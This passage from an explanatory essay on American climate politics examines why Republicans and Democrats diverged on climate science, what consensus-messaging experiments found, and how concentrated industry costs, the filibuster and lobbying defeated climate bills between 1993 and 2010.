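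Marshall's reply is plausible, but it does not explain why the parties diverged. The campaign could have divided them if Republican voters heard its arguments from people they trusted and Democratic voters did not. Those people would mostly have been conservative politicians and broadcasters. If so, the campaign was a major source of the arguments, but they influenced voters because party leaders repeated them.

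### Cues from party leaders

Few voters can judge a climate model. Guber's 2017 review cites a 1997 Pew survey in which 38% of Americans could not identify the greenhouse effect as an environmental danger, even with a short list of answers to choose from. So people often follow politicians and commentators they already trust, or react against ones they dislike. Political scientists call the signals these figures send elite cues. A Republican may doubt global warming because Republican leaders dismiss it, or because a prominent Democrat is campaigning about it.

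The timing fits this explanation, because politicians divided before voters did. Democrats and Republicans in Congress were already voting differently on environmental bills in the 1970s, when party made little difference to what voters thought. The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 openly challenged climate science, and the gap among voters opened several years later. By 2013, the two parties' average environmental voting scores in Congress were more than 70 points apart on a 100-point scale.

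*'Time to Wake Up'* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2020) traces the split through speeches in Congress. It covers all 2,727 speeches from 1996 to 2015 that mentioned climate change, global warming or greenhouse gas at least twice, and uses a statistical model to sort them into 18 topics by which words tended to appear together. In 1996 the parties did not differ reliably on the topics the study tracked over time. Afterwards Democrats talked more and more about extreme weather, public health and jobs in clean energy, while Republicans concentrated on the cost of climate bills, fossil fuel production and doubts about the science. After 2009 Republicans also relied more on anecdotes. One Texan congressman described a round of golf that began at 90°F and ended at 20°F, and joked that people would blame George W. Bush for the change.

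In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), Merkley and Stecula tested whether such messages affected opinion, and whose messages mattered. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism for every quarter from 2001 to 2014, and for every year from 1986. They then used software to count the relevant messages in news coverage and compared changes in coverage with changes in scepticism. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with increases in scepticism, including among Republicans. They also ran an experiment in which 3,000 Americans saw party cues, to check that the cues could change opinions. They concluded that Republicans were partly reacting against Democrats.

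The timing of the drop in Republican belief in global warming fits this account quite well. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, released a successful film about global warming in 2006 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC in 2007. Republican belief then dropped, even though John McCain, the party's 2008 presidential nominee, supported limits on emissions. If Republicans had simply been following their nominee, they should not have become more sceptical that year.

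Even with nearly 200 polls, the evidence is weaker than it might seem. Democrats talk about the climate most when they are proposing to do something about it, so a rise in scepticism after a burst of Democratic messages could also be a reaction to the proposal. The economy may have affected opinion too. Between March 2008 and March 2009, as the financial crisis spread, the share who thought warming had begun fell by 11 points among Republicans but also by 8 among Democrats. A cue from Gore or Barack Obama is unlikely to have made their own supporters more doubtful. The experiment avoids these problems, but its participants came from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks and were not a representative sample of Americans. It also could not reproduce the effect of hearing the same messages for years.

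Michael Tesler places more weight on conservative rhetoric. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared two subjects on which many American conservatives reject a scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news closely were much more likely to doubt global warming, but following the news made no difference to whether they accepted evolution. This counts against a general explanation such as conservative distrust of scientists, which should have produced the same pattern on both subjects. Religious teaching can sustain doubts about evolution whether or not people follow the news. Tesler also found that opinion on climate change varied with the amount of ideological rhetoric over time, between countries and in experiments.

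Tesler's findings are compatible with Merkley and Stecula's. A news report about a climate bill typically includes a Democrat who supports it and a Republican who objects. Republican viewers get both cues from the same report, so it is very hard to tell from years of news coverage how much of the effect came from each.

Voters also influence politicians. Guber and colleagues warned that studying speeches in Congress can make leaders seem to drive the whole conversation, when members seeking re-election also adapt to their voters. By 2010, according to McCright and Dunlap, scepticism about climate change had become a test Republican candidates had to pass. A politician who dismissed the science that year may have been following Republican voters as much as leading them.

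### Dislike of the proposed remedies

Most proposals for reducing emissions involve taxes, regulation or international treaties, all of which American conservatives tend to oppose. Many of them may doubt the problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) tested this idea in *Solution Aversion* by having Republicans and Democrats read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2°F during the 21st century, together with a proposed remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of the Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was free-market innovation in green technology, 55% agreed. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

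Campbell and Kay found a similar reaction on the left on another issue. People who favoured gun control played down the danger of violent burglaries when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. So the tendency does not seem to be limited to conservatives, and who shows it depends on the politics of the proposed solution.

A jump from 22% to 55% is very large for such a small change in the text. It suggests that many Republicans had no firm view about future temperatures, and that some used the question to show what they thought of regulation. Likewise, a respondent who tells Gallup that warming is natural may partly mean that they oppose carbon taxes. But the experiment measured what people said minutes after reading a few sentences, so it cannot establish how much dislike of remedies contributed to two decades of change.

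There are also good reasons to think that dislike of regulation was not enough by itself to divide the parties over climate science. Conservatives disliked regulation in 1990, yet most Republicans in Congress voted for the Clean Air Act amendments. The parties still did not differ in 1998, months after the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on emissions. A defender of the theory could reply that cutting carbon is a far bigger intervention than cleaning up exhausts, because nearly the whole economy ran on fossil fuels. They could add that the remedies only began to look likely when Congress debated serious bills after 2007, which would fit the fall in Republican belief reasonably well.

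The history of cap-and-trade complicates the theory further. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the limit. Conservatives who wanted market solutions to pollution used to like the idea, and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments used it against acid rain. Guber and colleagues describe how Republicans later rebranded it as "cap-and-tax". Since the parties had changed much more than the policy, this suggests that voters learn partly from their leaders which remedies to dislike.

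Some Republicans also had a financial reason for concern. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, point out that Republican voters are concentrated in places and jobs that depend on carbon-intensive industry. In their account, material interests and dislike of government intervention made Republicans receptive to fossil fuel companies and the conservative movement, which took advantage of this. This combined explanation is more convincing than any of its parts, but it is also harder to test.

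### Why education widened the gap

The partisan gap over climate change is wider among college graduates than among people with less schooling, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of scepticism. In McCright and Dunlap's polls, 79% of Democrats with a college degree said that warming had begun, compared with 45% of Republicans with one, a gap of 34 points. Among people without a degree, the figures were 59% and 40%, a gap of 19 points.

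The partisan gap is still clearly wider among more educated Americans. In Pew's 2026 survey, 63% of Democrats with no more than a high school diploma blamed human activity for warming, compared with 90% of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, the share was around one in five at every level of education. But Republicans with postgraduate degrees were more likely to blame natural patterns (48%) than those with a high school education or less (29%).

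Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) offered an influential explanation in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*. They tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and on their ability to reason with numbers, and asked them to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They grouped people by cultural values instead of party. Those who scored well on the tests were slightly more worried if they favoured equality and collective responsibility, but less worried if they favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, than people with the same values who scored poorly.

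Kahan argues that one person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but it can considerably affect that person's standing among friends, colleagues and fellow churchgoers. It is therefore in people's own interest to believe what their group believes. On this view, more scientific knowledge can widen the division, because people who reason well are better at finding arguments for their group's belief and faults in the evidence against it.

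The trouble is that the survey did not observe anyone reasoning in this way. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argued that people who sincerely want the right answer could produce the same results if they trust different sources. A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose two people each start with a 50% belief in human-caused warming and read the same scientific report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is

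odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of this report if warming is real ÷ chance of this report if it is not).

Suppose two people who each think there is a 50% chance that warming is real read a report from climate scientists saying that it is. The first trusts the scientists, and puts the chance of such a report at 90% if warming is real and 10% if it is not. That reader's belief rises to 90%. The second thinks scientists would probably sound the alarm in either case, and puts the chances at 90% and 80%, so their belief rises only to about 53%. Both reasoned correctly from their assumptions, and neither was protecting an identity. Educated people read more reports, so their beliefs have more opportunities to diverge.

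*Reasoning about Climate Change* (Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, 2023) counts more directly against Kahan's explanation. In this experiment, people evaluated arguments for and against human-caused warming, and some had to answer quickly or while remembering something else, which limited how much they could think. If people use reasoning to defend their party, those with more time to think should have divided more by party. Instead, thinking longer brought their judgments closer to what they already believed about the climate, and party had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for those beliefs. But the experiment cannot show where those beliefs came from, and identity may have shaped them years before.

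A simpler explanation for the gap among educated people may be that they follow politics more closely and know where their party stands. In Guber's analysis of the 2010 poll, Democrats who said they understood global warming well worried about it more than other Democrats did, while Republicans who said so worried less than other Republicans. Self-reported understanding is a poor test of knowledge but may be a fair measure of how much political argument someone has heard. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) reported results consistent with this in *Individuals with Greater Science Literacy and Education Have More Polarized Beliefs on Controversial Science Topics*. They found wider political or religious divisions among more educated people on climate change, stem cell research and evolution, but little such pattern for genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which American parties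 had not fought over much.

An older study fits this account less well. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the 1997 debate over the Kyoto Protocol and found that the people who divided by party were mainly those who knew little about global warming. Perhaps the cues were new then, and better-informed people already had opinions that a few weeks of argument did not change.

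### Which explanations the evidence can tell apart

The evidence is good enough to reject some simple explanations. Lack of education cannot be the main cause, because Democrats and Republicans with degrees disagree more than those without. A general conservative hostility to science does not fit Tesler's comparison with evolution. The subject itself did not make division inevitable either, since voters worried about warming for years without dividing over it.

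It is much harder to separate the effect of the campaign of doubt from that of Republican leaders. Senators who dismissed climate science often used arguments and experts supplied by the think tanks, so a voter persuaded by a senator had also heard from the campaign indirectly. Researchers can count how often politicians and industry groups appeared in the news, but they cannot tell from those counts what Republican politicians would have said without the think tanks.

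The effect of proposed remedies on voters' views of climate science is also hard to isolate, because voters usually hear about a remedy from someone in a party. An experimenter can separate the remedy's influence from the party's by pairing a statement about temperature with a remedy, without saying who proposed it. In 2009, voters encountered both influences together, as Republican leaders attacked a Democratic president's cap-and-trade plan. Comparing opinion in countries where conservative parties accepted similar policies helps somewhat, though those countries also differ from the United States in other ways.

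Researchers could have settled more of this if they had interviewed the same people every year in the 1990s, recording what they watched and read, which party they supported and what they thought of each proposed policy. They could then have distinguished people who changed their minds from people who changed parties, and checked whether doubts about the science came before or after opposition to the policies. Gallup's polls are the best long record available, but Gallup interviewed a new sample of about 1,000 people each spring, so researchers can't use them to do either.

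The parties now disagree about climate policy as well as the science. In Pew's 2026 survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026). Nearly half of right-leaning respondents under 30 thought the country was doing too little, compared with 21% of Republicans over 50. It is too early to know whether the younger group will keep that view as they age.

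## Does telling people that scientists agree change what they believe or support?

Only about half of Americans know that most scientists think global warming is happening. In April 2026, 54% of the 1,068 adults interviewed for *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a regular survey by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, said this. Another 25% said that scientists disagree a lot about it, and 19% did not know enough to say. The question was easy because it did not ask about the cause of the warming or the size of the majority. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) reports that when an earlier survey asked for a percentage, only 13% of Americans put scientific agreement at 90% or more. The counts of published papers put it at 97% or higher.

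Some psychologists think that correcting people's estimates of scientific agreement would increase support for climate policy. Their method, consensus messaging, is to tell people what share of scientists agree. In experiments, people who see such a message estimate that share much more accurately afterwards, but their own beliefs about the climate shift only slightly, and their support for action hardly changes.

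### The gateway belief model

The best-known theory of how consensus messaging could work is the gateway belief model, which has three links:

1. People who learn that 97% of climate scientists agree raise their estimate of scientific agreement.
2. They then become more convinced that warming is happening and that humans cause it, and they worry about it more.
3. Because they are more convinced and more worried, they want more action.

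The theory assumes that most people cannot judge climate research for themselves and rely on expert agreement instead. It predicts that the effect will shrink at each link, because the message contains nothing about worry or policy.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) ran the first full test in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. They asked 1,104 Americans for their views on scales from 0 to 100, showed most of them some version of the 97% message, and then asked again. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 points compared with a control group. The researchers also estimated how strongly a change at each step went with a change at the next. For example, a one-point rise in perceived agreement went with a rise of 0.12 points in the belief that warming is happening and 0.15 points in the belief that humans cause it.

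Multiplying these estimates along the chain gives the change in support that the model predicts:

- Belief that warming is happening: 0.12 × 12.8 = 1.54 points
- Belief that humans cause it: 0.15 × 12.8 = 1.92 points
- Worry: (0.07 × 12.8) + (0.07 × 1.54) + (0.13 × 1.92) = 1.25 points
- Support for action: (0.08 × 1.54) + (0.08 × 1.92) + (0.19 × 1.25) = 0.51 points

A rise of almost 13 points in perceived agreement among scientists leads to about half a point more support for action, on a 100-point scale where average support was already 75.

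*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) reports a later, larger experiment with 6,301 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex, region, education, ethnicity and political ideology. Half read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused global warming is happening, and the other half sorted words. Questions about drunk-driving laws, the Apple Watch and a Star Wars film helped hide the study's purpose.

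Estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points among people who read the message and by 0.6 points among those who didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for action rose by 0.11 points among readers and 0.03 points among the others. This difference was small, but the sample was large enough to make it statistically significant. Conservatives raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than liberals did, but they also had more room to, since they started at 62% and liberals at 76%.

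These experiments test the first link in the model much better than the last. The researchers randomly chose who saw the message, so they can be confident that it changed people's estimates. They did not randomize worry. People whose worry increased also tended to become more supportive of action, but something else could have caused both changes, such as a tendency to answer more emphatically the second time. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that confirming this part of the model would take separate experiments.

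### The same message in 27 countries

Almost all the early experiments took place in the United States or other rich Western countries. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested the message on 10,527 people across six continents in the summer of 2023. They found participants mainly through social media, mailing lists and personal networks, so the samples do not represent whole countries. About 68% had a university degree and 82% lived in towns or cities. The national samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany.

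Participants first estimated how many climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average guess was about 85%, so these people already knew much more than the Americans in the 2019 experiment, whose average was 67%. A computer then assigned each of them at random to one of three messages:

- The classic message gave the 97% figure.
- The updated message added that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change constitutes a crisis.
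- The control message was that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

After a distracting paragraph about the film *Dune 2*, participants estimated scientific agreement again and gave their own views.

The results are usually reported as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Published values of d from the 2019 and 2023 experiments are not directly comparable. Van der Linden's team divided by the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, which is smaller than the standard deviation of the answers themselves because most people changed little. Većkalov's team compared the groups' final answers. The middle column below shows the American results recalculated with the standard deviation of the answers, for a fairer comparison.

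| Outcome | United States, as published | United States, recalculated | 27 countries, classic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific agreement | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Belief that warming is happening | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The recalculated figures show very similar effects on beliefs and worry in the two experiments. The effect on perceived scientific agreement was larger in the American experiment, probably because its participants had more to learn about the consensus.

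If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would move an average person to the 68th percentile of those who did not see the message, while an effect of 0.05 would move them only to the 52nd.

The experiment provides only weak evidence on whether the message affects support for public action. The plausible range for the effect was −0.03 to 0.08, and the data were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had a small one. A slight increase in support is therefore possible, but a large one is very unlikely. Participants said only whether society should do more or less about climate change, and agreeing that it should do more is easier than supporting a tax or a ban.

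Telling people that 88% of scientists also see climate change as a crisis added nothing to belief, worry or support. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that participants already had a fairly accurate idea of that figure, and that it may be too low to impress people. The messages did not backfire among right-leaning participants or those who distrusted climate scientists. Both groups corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than other participants did, mostly because their initial estimates were less accurate.

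In other experiments, too, consensus messages mostly changed how much agreement people thought there was among scientists. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) put a consensus statement inside a news article, which is closer to how people might ordinarily see one. Their 1,048 participants learned as much from the article as from a bare statement, but their other attitudes to climate change did not change. Većkalov's team also cites two reviews that pooled earlier experiments. They estimated an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement and 0.09 to 0.12 on people's own beliefs and worry. One found that climate messages, including consensus messages, had no effect on support for public action.

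Van der Linden and colleagues argue that small effects can matter when a message is short, cheap and can reach millions of people. They estimate that an effect of 0.15 would raise public support from 50% to 54%. By the same conversion, the recalculated effect on support for action would add a little over one percentage point. That could decide a very close referendum, but only if nearly everyone saw the message and the effect lasted until the vote.

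Researchers know less about how long the effects last. In some experiments, people still gave more accurate estimates of scientific agreement days or weeks later. Repeating the message may help people who also hear claims against it, though Većkalov and colleagues expect each repetition to add less as people learn the figure. In *Time and Skeptical Opinion Content Erode the Effects of Science Coverage on Climate Beliefs and Attitudes* (2022), Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested news articles about climate science rather than the 97% figure alone. Their American readers became better informed at first, but the improvement faded in later interviews, and opinion articles sceptical of the science also eroded it.

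### Whom people count as an expert

Dan Kahan doubted that consensus messaging could work at all. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman argued that people decide who is an expert partly by whether they like the expert's conclusion. They showed American adults the photograph and impressive academic record of an invented scientist, along with an extract from the scientist's book. Some participants read an extract that presented global warming as a serious and established risk, while others read one that called the evidence inconclusive. Participants then said whether the scientist was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert.

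In one experiment, people judged whether a scientist was an expert. The scientist's qualifications were the same in both versions, but the scientist's position differed. When the scientist warned of serious risk, people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom were over 70 percentage points less likely to accept the scientist as an expert than people who favoured equality and collective responsibility. When the scientist expressed doubt, the second group was less likely to do so, by over 50 points. If people also judge experts this way outside the laboratory, each side will remember more experts who agree with it, and both may sincerely believe that most scientists agree with them.

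The result, like that of Kahan's survey on science literacy, does not prove that people were protecting their standing in a group. People who sincerely think the evidence is weak would also have a reason to doubt a scientist who calls it conclusive.

Kahan's theory also implied that a message about scientific consensus would divide people further, but most of the evidence is against this. Conservatives in the 2015, 2019 and 2023 experiments moved towards the scientists' position. An American experiment in 2016 found that the message backfired among people with extreme free-market views, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that a larger one the following year did not reproduce this.

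Even so, the theory may help explain why perceived agreement changes so much more than people's own beliefs. A conservative can accept that 97% of climate scientists blame humans for warming and still conclude that climate scientists are biased. Van der Linden and colleagues argue in favour of the gateway model that people find it less threatening to change their view of what scientists think than to change their own worldview. That makes perceived agreement easy to change, but it also lets people accept the 97% figure without accepting much else.

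*The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (Kahan, 2017) reanalysed the data from the original gateway experiment and reported that people who had seen the message that scientists agree did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. According to Kahan, the original statistical model had hidden this by assuming the links it was meant to test.

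Van der Linden and colleagues replied that Kahan had looked only at people's final answers. They compared how much each person changed, which is a more sensitive test, and found significant effects on worry and on the belief that humans cause warming. The effects on support for action and on the belief that warming is happening were in the expected direction but did not reach the usual standard for significance. They attributed this to unequal group sizes, with 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group. They also argued that a message can affect support indirectly even when its overall effect is too small to detect.

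The larger American experiment found a significant effect on every outcome, which largely settled the statistical dispute in favour of van der Linden's team. It did much less to answer Kahan's practical objection, because a sample of 6,301 can detect a difference too small to matter in politics. The experiments also gave people the 97% figure unchallenged, whereas politicians and commentators would dispute it in public debate. Van der Linden's team accepts that competing claims can cancel the message's effect. Warning people in advance about misleading arguments preserves some of that effect.

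The 2026 survey gives another reason to doubt that everyone must perceive scientific agreement before accepting human-caused warming. In it, 59% of Americans said that humans cause most of the warming, but only 54% knew that most scientists think warming is happening. So at least 5% of respondents accepted human-caused warming without knowing that most scientists think the planet is warming at all.

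### What people believe and what they vote on

Most Americans already say they want action. In February 2026, Covering Climate Now, which supports climate journalists, publicised a Yale and George Mason survey under the title *Americans Care About Climate Change More Than You Think*. Six in ten respondents wanted to vote for a candidate who supports climate action, but they could say so without giving up anything else they wanted from a candidate.

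Many people are concerned about global warming, but far fewer feel strongly about it. In the Yale and George Mason survey of April 2026, 66% of respondents were at least somewhat worried about it, but only 29% were very worried. While 65% called it at least somewhat important to them personally, only 14% called it extremely important. Only 4% often discussed it with family or friends, and 35% never did. The share who heard about it in the media at least once a month had fallen to 39%, from a peak of 57% a few years earlier.

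Americans give climate change a lower priority than most other issues. In January 2023, 37% told Pew that it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th of 21 issues. In Gallup's survey of registered voters before the 2024 presidential election, 52% said the candidates' positions on the economy were extremely important to their vote. Only 21% said the same about climate change, which ranked near the bottom of 22 issues.

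These averages combine two parties with very different views. In the 2023 Pew survey, 59% of Democrats called climate change a top priority, compared with 13% of Republicans. Insurance Journal reports that in every Pew poll over the past decade, the parties have been at least 51 points apart on whether the federal government should do more about it. So most people who care strongly about the climate already support the party that promises action. Republicans who accept the science could put more pressure on their own politicians, but few rank the issue highly enough to change their vote.

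People may sincerely care about the climate and still rank it below rent, health care or a job, especially if they doubt that one government can do much about a global problem. The experiments of 2019 and 2023 did not test whether consensus messages change these priorities, because participants did not rank climate change against anything else. But priorities matter to members of Congress, who have to judge how many votes a climate law would win or lose them. A voter who favours the law but votes based on the economy gives them little reason to risk supporting it.

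## How did concentrated costs keep Congress from passing a climate law?

Members of Congress gain little support by voting for a climate law, because most voters rank other issues higher. They also set themselves against the companies and unions that would bear the costs. Between 1993 and 2010, an energy tax, a climate treaty and several bills to cap greenhouse gas emissions all failed for lack of support in Congress. Far more people stood to gain from these measures than opposed them, but the opponents had much stronger organisations.

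### Why a small group can defeat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People who share an interest often fail to organise, because those who do nothing also benefit. If a campaign for clean air succeeds, people who gave no money breathe the cleaner air too. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to justify campaigning alone.

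Suppose a policy would cost an industry $10 billion and bring 300 million people $20 billion. The country as a whole would gain $10 billion. But each citizen would gain only about $67, while each firm, if there are 50 of them, would lose an average of $200 million. What a campaign is worth to any of them is

value of campaigning = change in the chance of passage × amount at stake.

A firm that spends $5 million and lowers the policy's chances by five percentage points avoids an expected loss of $10 million. A citizen who gives $20 would have to raise the chances by 30 points to break even, which no $20 donation can do. If every citizen gave $20, they would raise $6 billion, but none of them has a financial reason to contribute.

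Climate policy is an extreme case because many of the people it would benefit live abroad or are not yet born, so they cannot vote in American elections.

Olson's theory predicts more failure than has occurred, though. Environmental groups have millions of paying members, and Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 over carmakers' objections. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that policies with concentrated costs and widespread benefits can pass if someone rouses the public and puts opponents on the defensive, often after a scandal or disaster. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics, and Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is a standard example.

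### Four defeats

| Year | Measure | What happened | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Tax on the energy content of fuels (BTU tax) | The House passed it 219–213; Senate Democrats removed it | Republicans, oil-state Democrats, manufacturers, oil companies, farm groups |
| 1997 | Terms of the future Kyoto Protocol | The Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution against them, 95–0 | Both parties, coal and oil companies, carmakers, major unions |
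| 2003 | McCain–Lieberman cap on emissions | The Senate rejected it, 55–43 | Most Republicans, ten Democrats, manufacturers |
| 2009–2010 | Waxman–Markey cap on emissions | The House passed it 219–212; the Senate never voted on it | Nearly all Republicans, Democrats from coal and oil regions, much of industry |

President Bill Clinton proposed the BTU tax, an energy tax named after the British thermal unit, mainly to reduce the budget deficit. No House Republican voted for the budget bill that contained it. Democrats had a majority of only two on the Senate Finance Committee, so David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, could block the tax by siding with the Republicans. Congress instead raised the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon. Many House Democrats who had backed the BTU tax lost their seats in 1994. In Washington, "getting BTU'd" came to mean taking a risky vote for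 a measure that the Senate then abandons.

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the 1997 resolution. It urged Clinton not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the economy, or that required emissions cuts from rich countries without setting limits for developing ones. The main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, feared that factories would move to countries without limits. The resolution was not binding, but ratifying a treaty takes 67 votes in the Senate, so Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol. The 95–0 vote makes the Senate look more hostile to action than it was, because senators such as John Kerry, who wanted a treaty, supported the resolution as a negotiating position.

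The McCain–Lieberman bill would have returned emissions from most of the economy to their 2000 level by 2010 and let companies trade emissions permits. Six Republicans voted for it. When its sponsors tried again in 2005, it received only 38 votes, according to political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013).

The Waxman–Markey bill, named after its Democratic sponsors, Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, came closest to becoming law. It would have cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. To win votes, the sponsors gave away many of the emission permits, especially to electric utilities. The House passed the bill with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against. The environmental group LCV's *Climate Change and Clean Energy* notes that neither chamber had passed an economy-wide cap on greenhouse gases before. The Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave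 up on a companion bill in July 2010.

### The filibuster and the coal states

In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes three fifths of the full Senate, normally 60 votes. *Why Warner-Lieberman Failed* quotes this rule in its analysis of another cap-and-trade bill, which failed in 2008 although senators voted 48–36 to move it forward.

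Each state also has two senators whatever its population, so West Virginia, with under two million people, has as many as California. In 2009 coal produced nearly half of American electricity, and states across the Midwest and Appalachia relied on it to power their factories. Democrats held many of those states' Senate seats. Joe Manchin, the Democratic governor of West Virginia, won a Senate seat in 2010 after running an advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill.

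The House vote on Waxman–Markey gives a rough estimate of how many Republican votes the bill needed in the Senate. Of the 255 House Democrats who voted, 44, or 17%, opposed it. If the same share of Senate Democrats had opposed it, a caucus of 60, the most the party held in those years, would have supplied about 50 votes, and the bill would have needed about ten Republicans. It probably needed more than that, because coal states have more weight in the Senate than in the House.

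Democrats could have tried to avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, which lets tax and spending measures pass with a simple majority. Joe Romm, a climate writer at the Center for American Progress, argued in the environmental magazine Grist that failing to do this was probably the campaign's biggest strategic mistake. Reid considered it in March 2009, but the heads of Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of it, according to a book by the journalist Eric Pooley, quoted by Romm. Duke supported the bill but burned a great deal of coal, and its chief executive saw the 60-vote threshold as a way to ensure that the bill would meet the company's terms.

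Skocpol thought Romm's plan was a fantasy. In Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, she pointed out that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 for a Republican proposal to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. The vote shows that there wasn't enough support for using reconciliation, but it doesn't prove that a climate bill lacked a majority, because some Democrats may have objected to the procedure rather than the policy. The BTU tax is also evidence against blaming only the filibuster, because it failed despite being part of a reconciliation bill. Democrats did use reconciliation for the clean-energy subsidies of 2022, which offered companies money instead of capping their emissions.

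### Measuring the lobbying

American law requires paid lobbyists to report their clients, the issues they lobby on and what they earn. In *The climate lobby*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2018) searched these reports for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 that matched. For each year, Brulle calculated the share of each sector's reports that matched and attributed the same share of the sector's lobbying budget to climate change.

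Using this method, Brulle estimated that organisations spent over $2 billion on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all spending on federal lobbying. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. Brulle also found that these three sectors and the main business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

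The ratio does not mean that opponents of climate laws outspent supporters by ten to one, because the reports do not record which side a lobbyist took and the sectors were divided. Brulle cites research showing that utilities with a lot of gas-fired capacity lobbied for Waxman–Markey, while those that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies belonged to both a coalition that supported a cap and one that opposed it, perhaps so that any law that passed would suit them. The total is also approximate, because the method assumes that a report mentioning climate change covered as much spending as the sector's other reports. The total excludes advertising and public relations.

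Spending on climate lobbying never exceeded $50 million a year up to 2006, reached $362 million in 2009, and then dropped steeply. Companies lobbied most when Congress was most likely to act, so a simple comparison of spending with results would be misleading. Brulle did not try to measure whether the lobbying worked, but he cites a study of 98 policy issues that found each side's resources had few consistent effects on who won.

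The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode did try to measure the effect of lobbying on Waxman–Markey. They first needed to know which companies would gain or lose, without relying on what the companies said. For this they used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether an event will happen. If a bet that pays $1 when a cap-and-trade law passes costs 50 cents, bettors think passage has about a 50% chance. Meng and Rode compared movements in that price with movements in companies' shares. The basic calculation is

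effect of the law on a firm's value = unexplained change in its share price ÷ change in the chance of passage.

For example, if the law's chance of passing rose from 50% to 55% and a firm's shares fell 0.5% more than other market news could explain, investors expected the law to reduce the firm's value by 10% (0.5% ÷ 0.05).

Companies with more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists Boeing, Marathon Oil, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric among the expected winners. Accounts of the study either describe the two sides' total spending as comparable or say the winners spent slightly more. But when Meng and Rode fitted a game-theoretic model to the data, they found that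 the losers' lobbying was more effective. They concluded that lobbying had lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The $60 billion in Gabbatiss's headline is 13% of $467 billion, an earlier estimate of the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure.

If the estimate is right, lobbying made a real difference, but even without it the bill would have had only a slightly better than even chance of passing. The 13-point figure also depends heavily on the model, because Meng and Rode inferred influence from spending and share prices and did not observe any senator changing position. McMahon adds in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that their data covered only listed companies, which accounted for about 86% of lobbying on the bill, and that they could not rule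 out the influence of other events, such as the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy.

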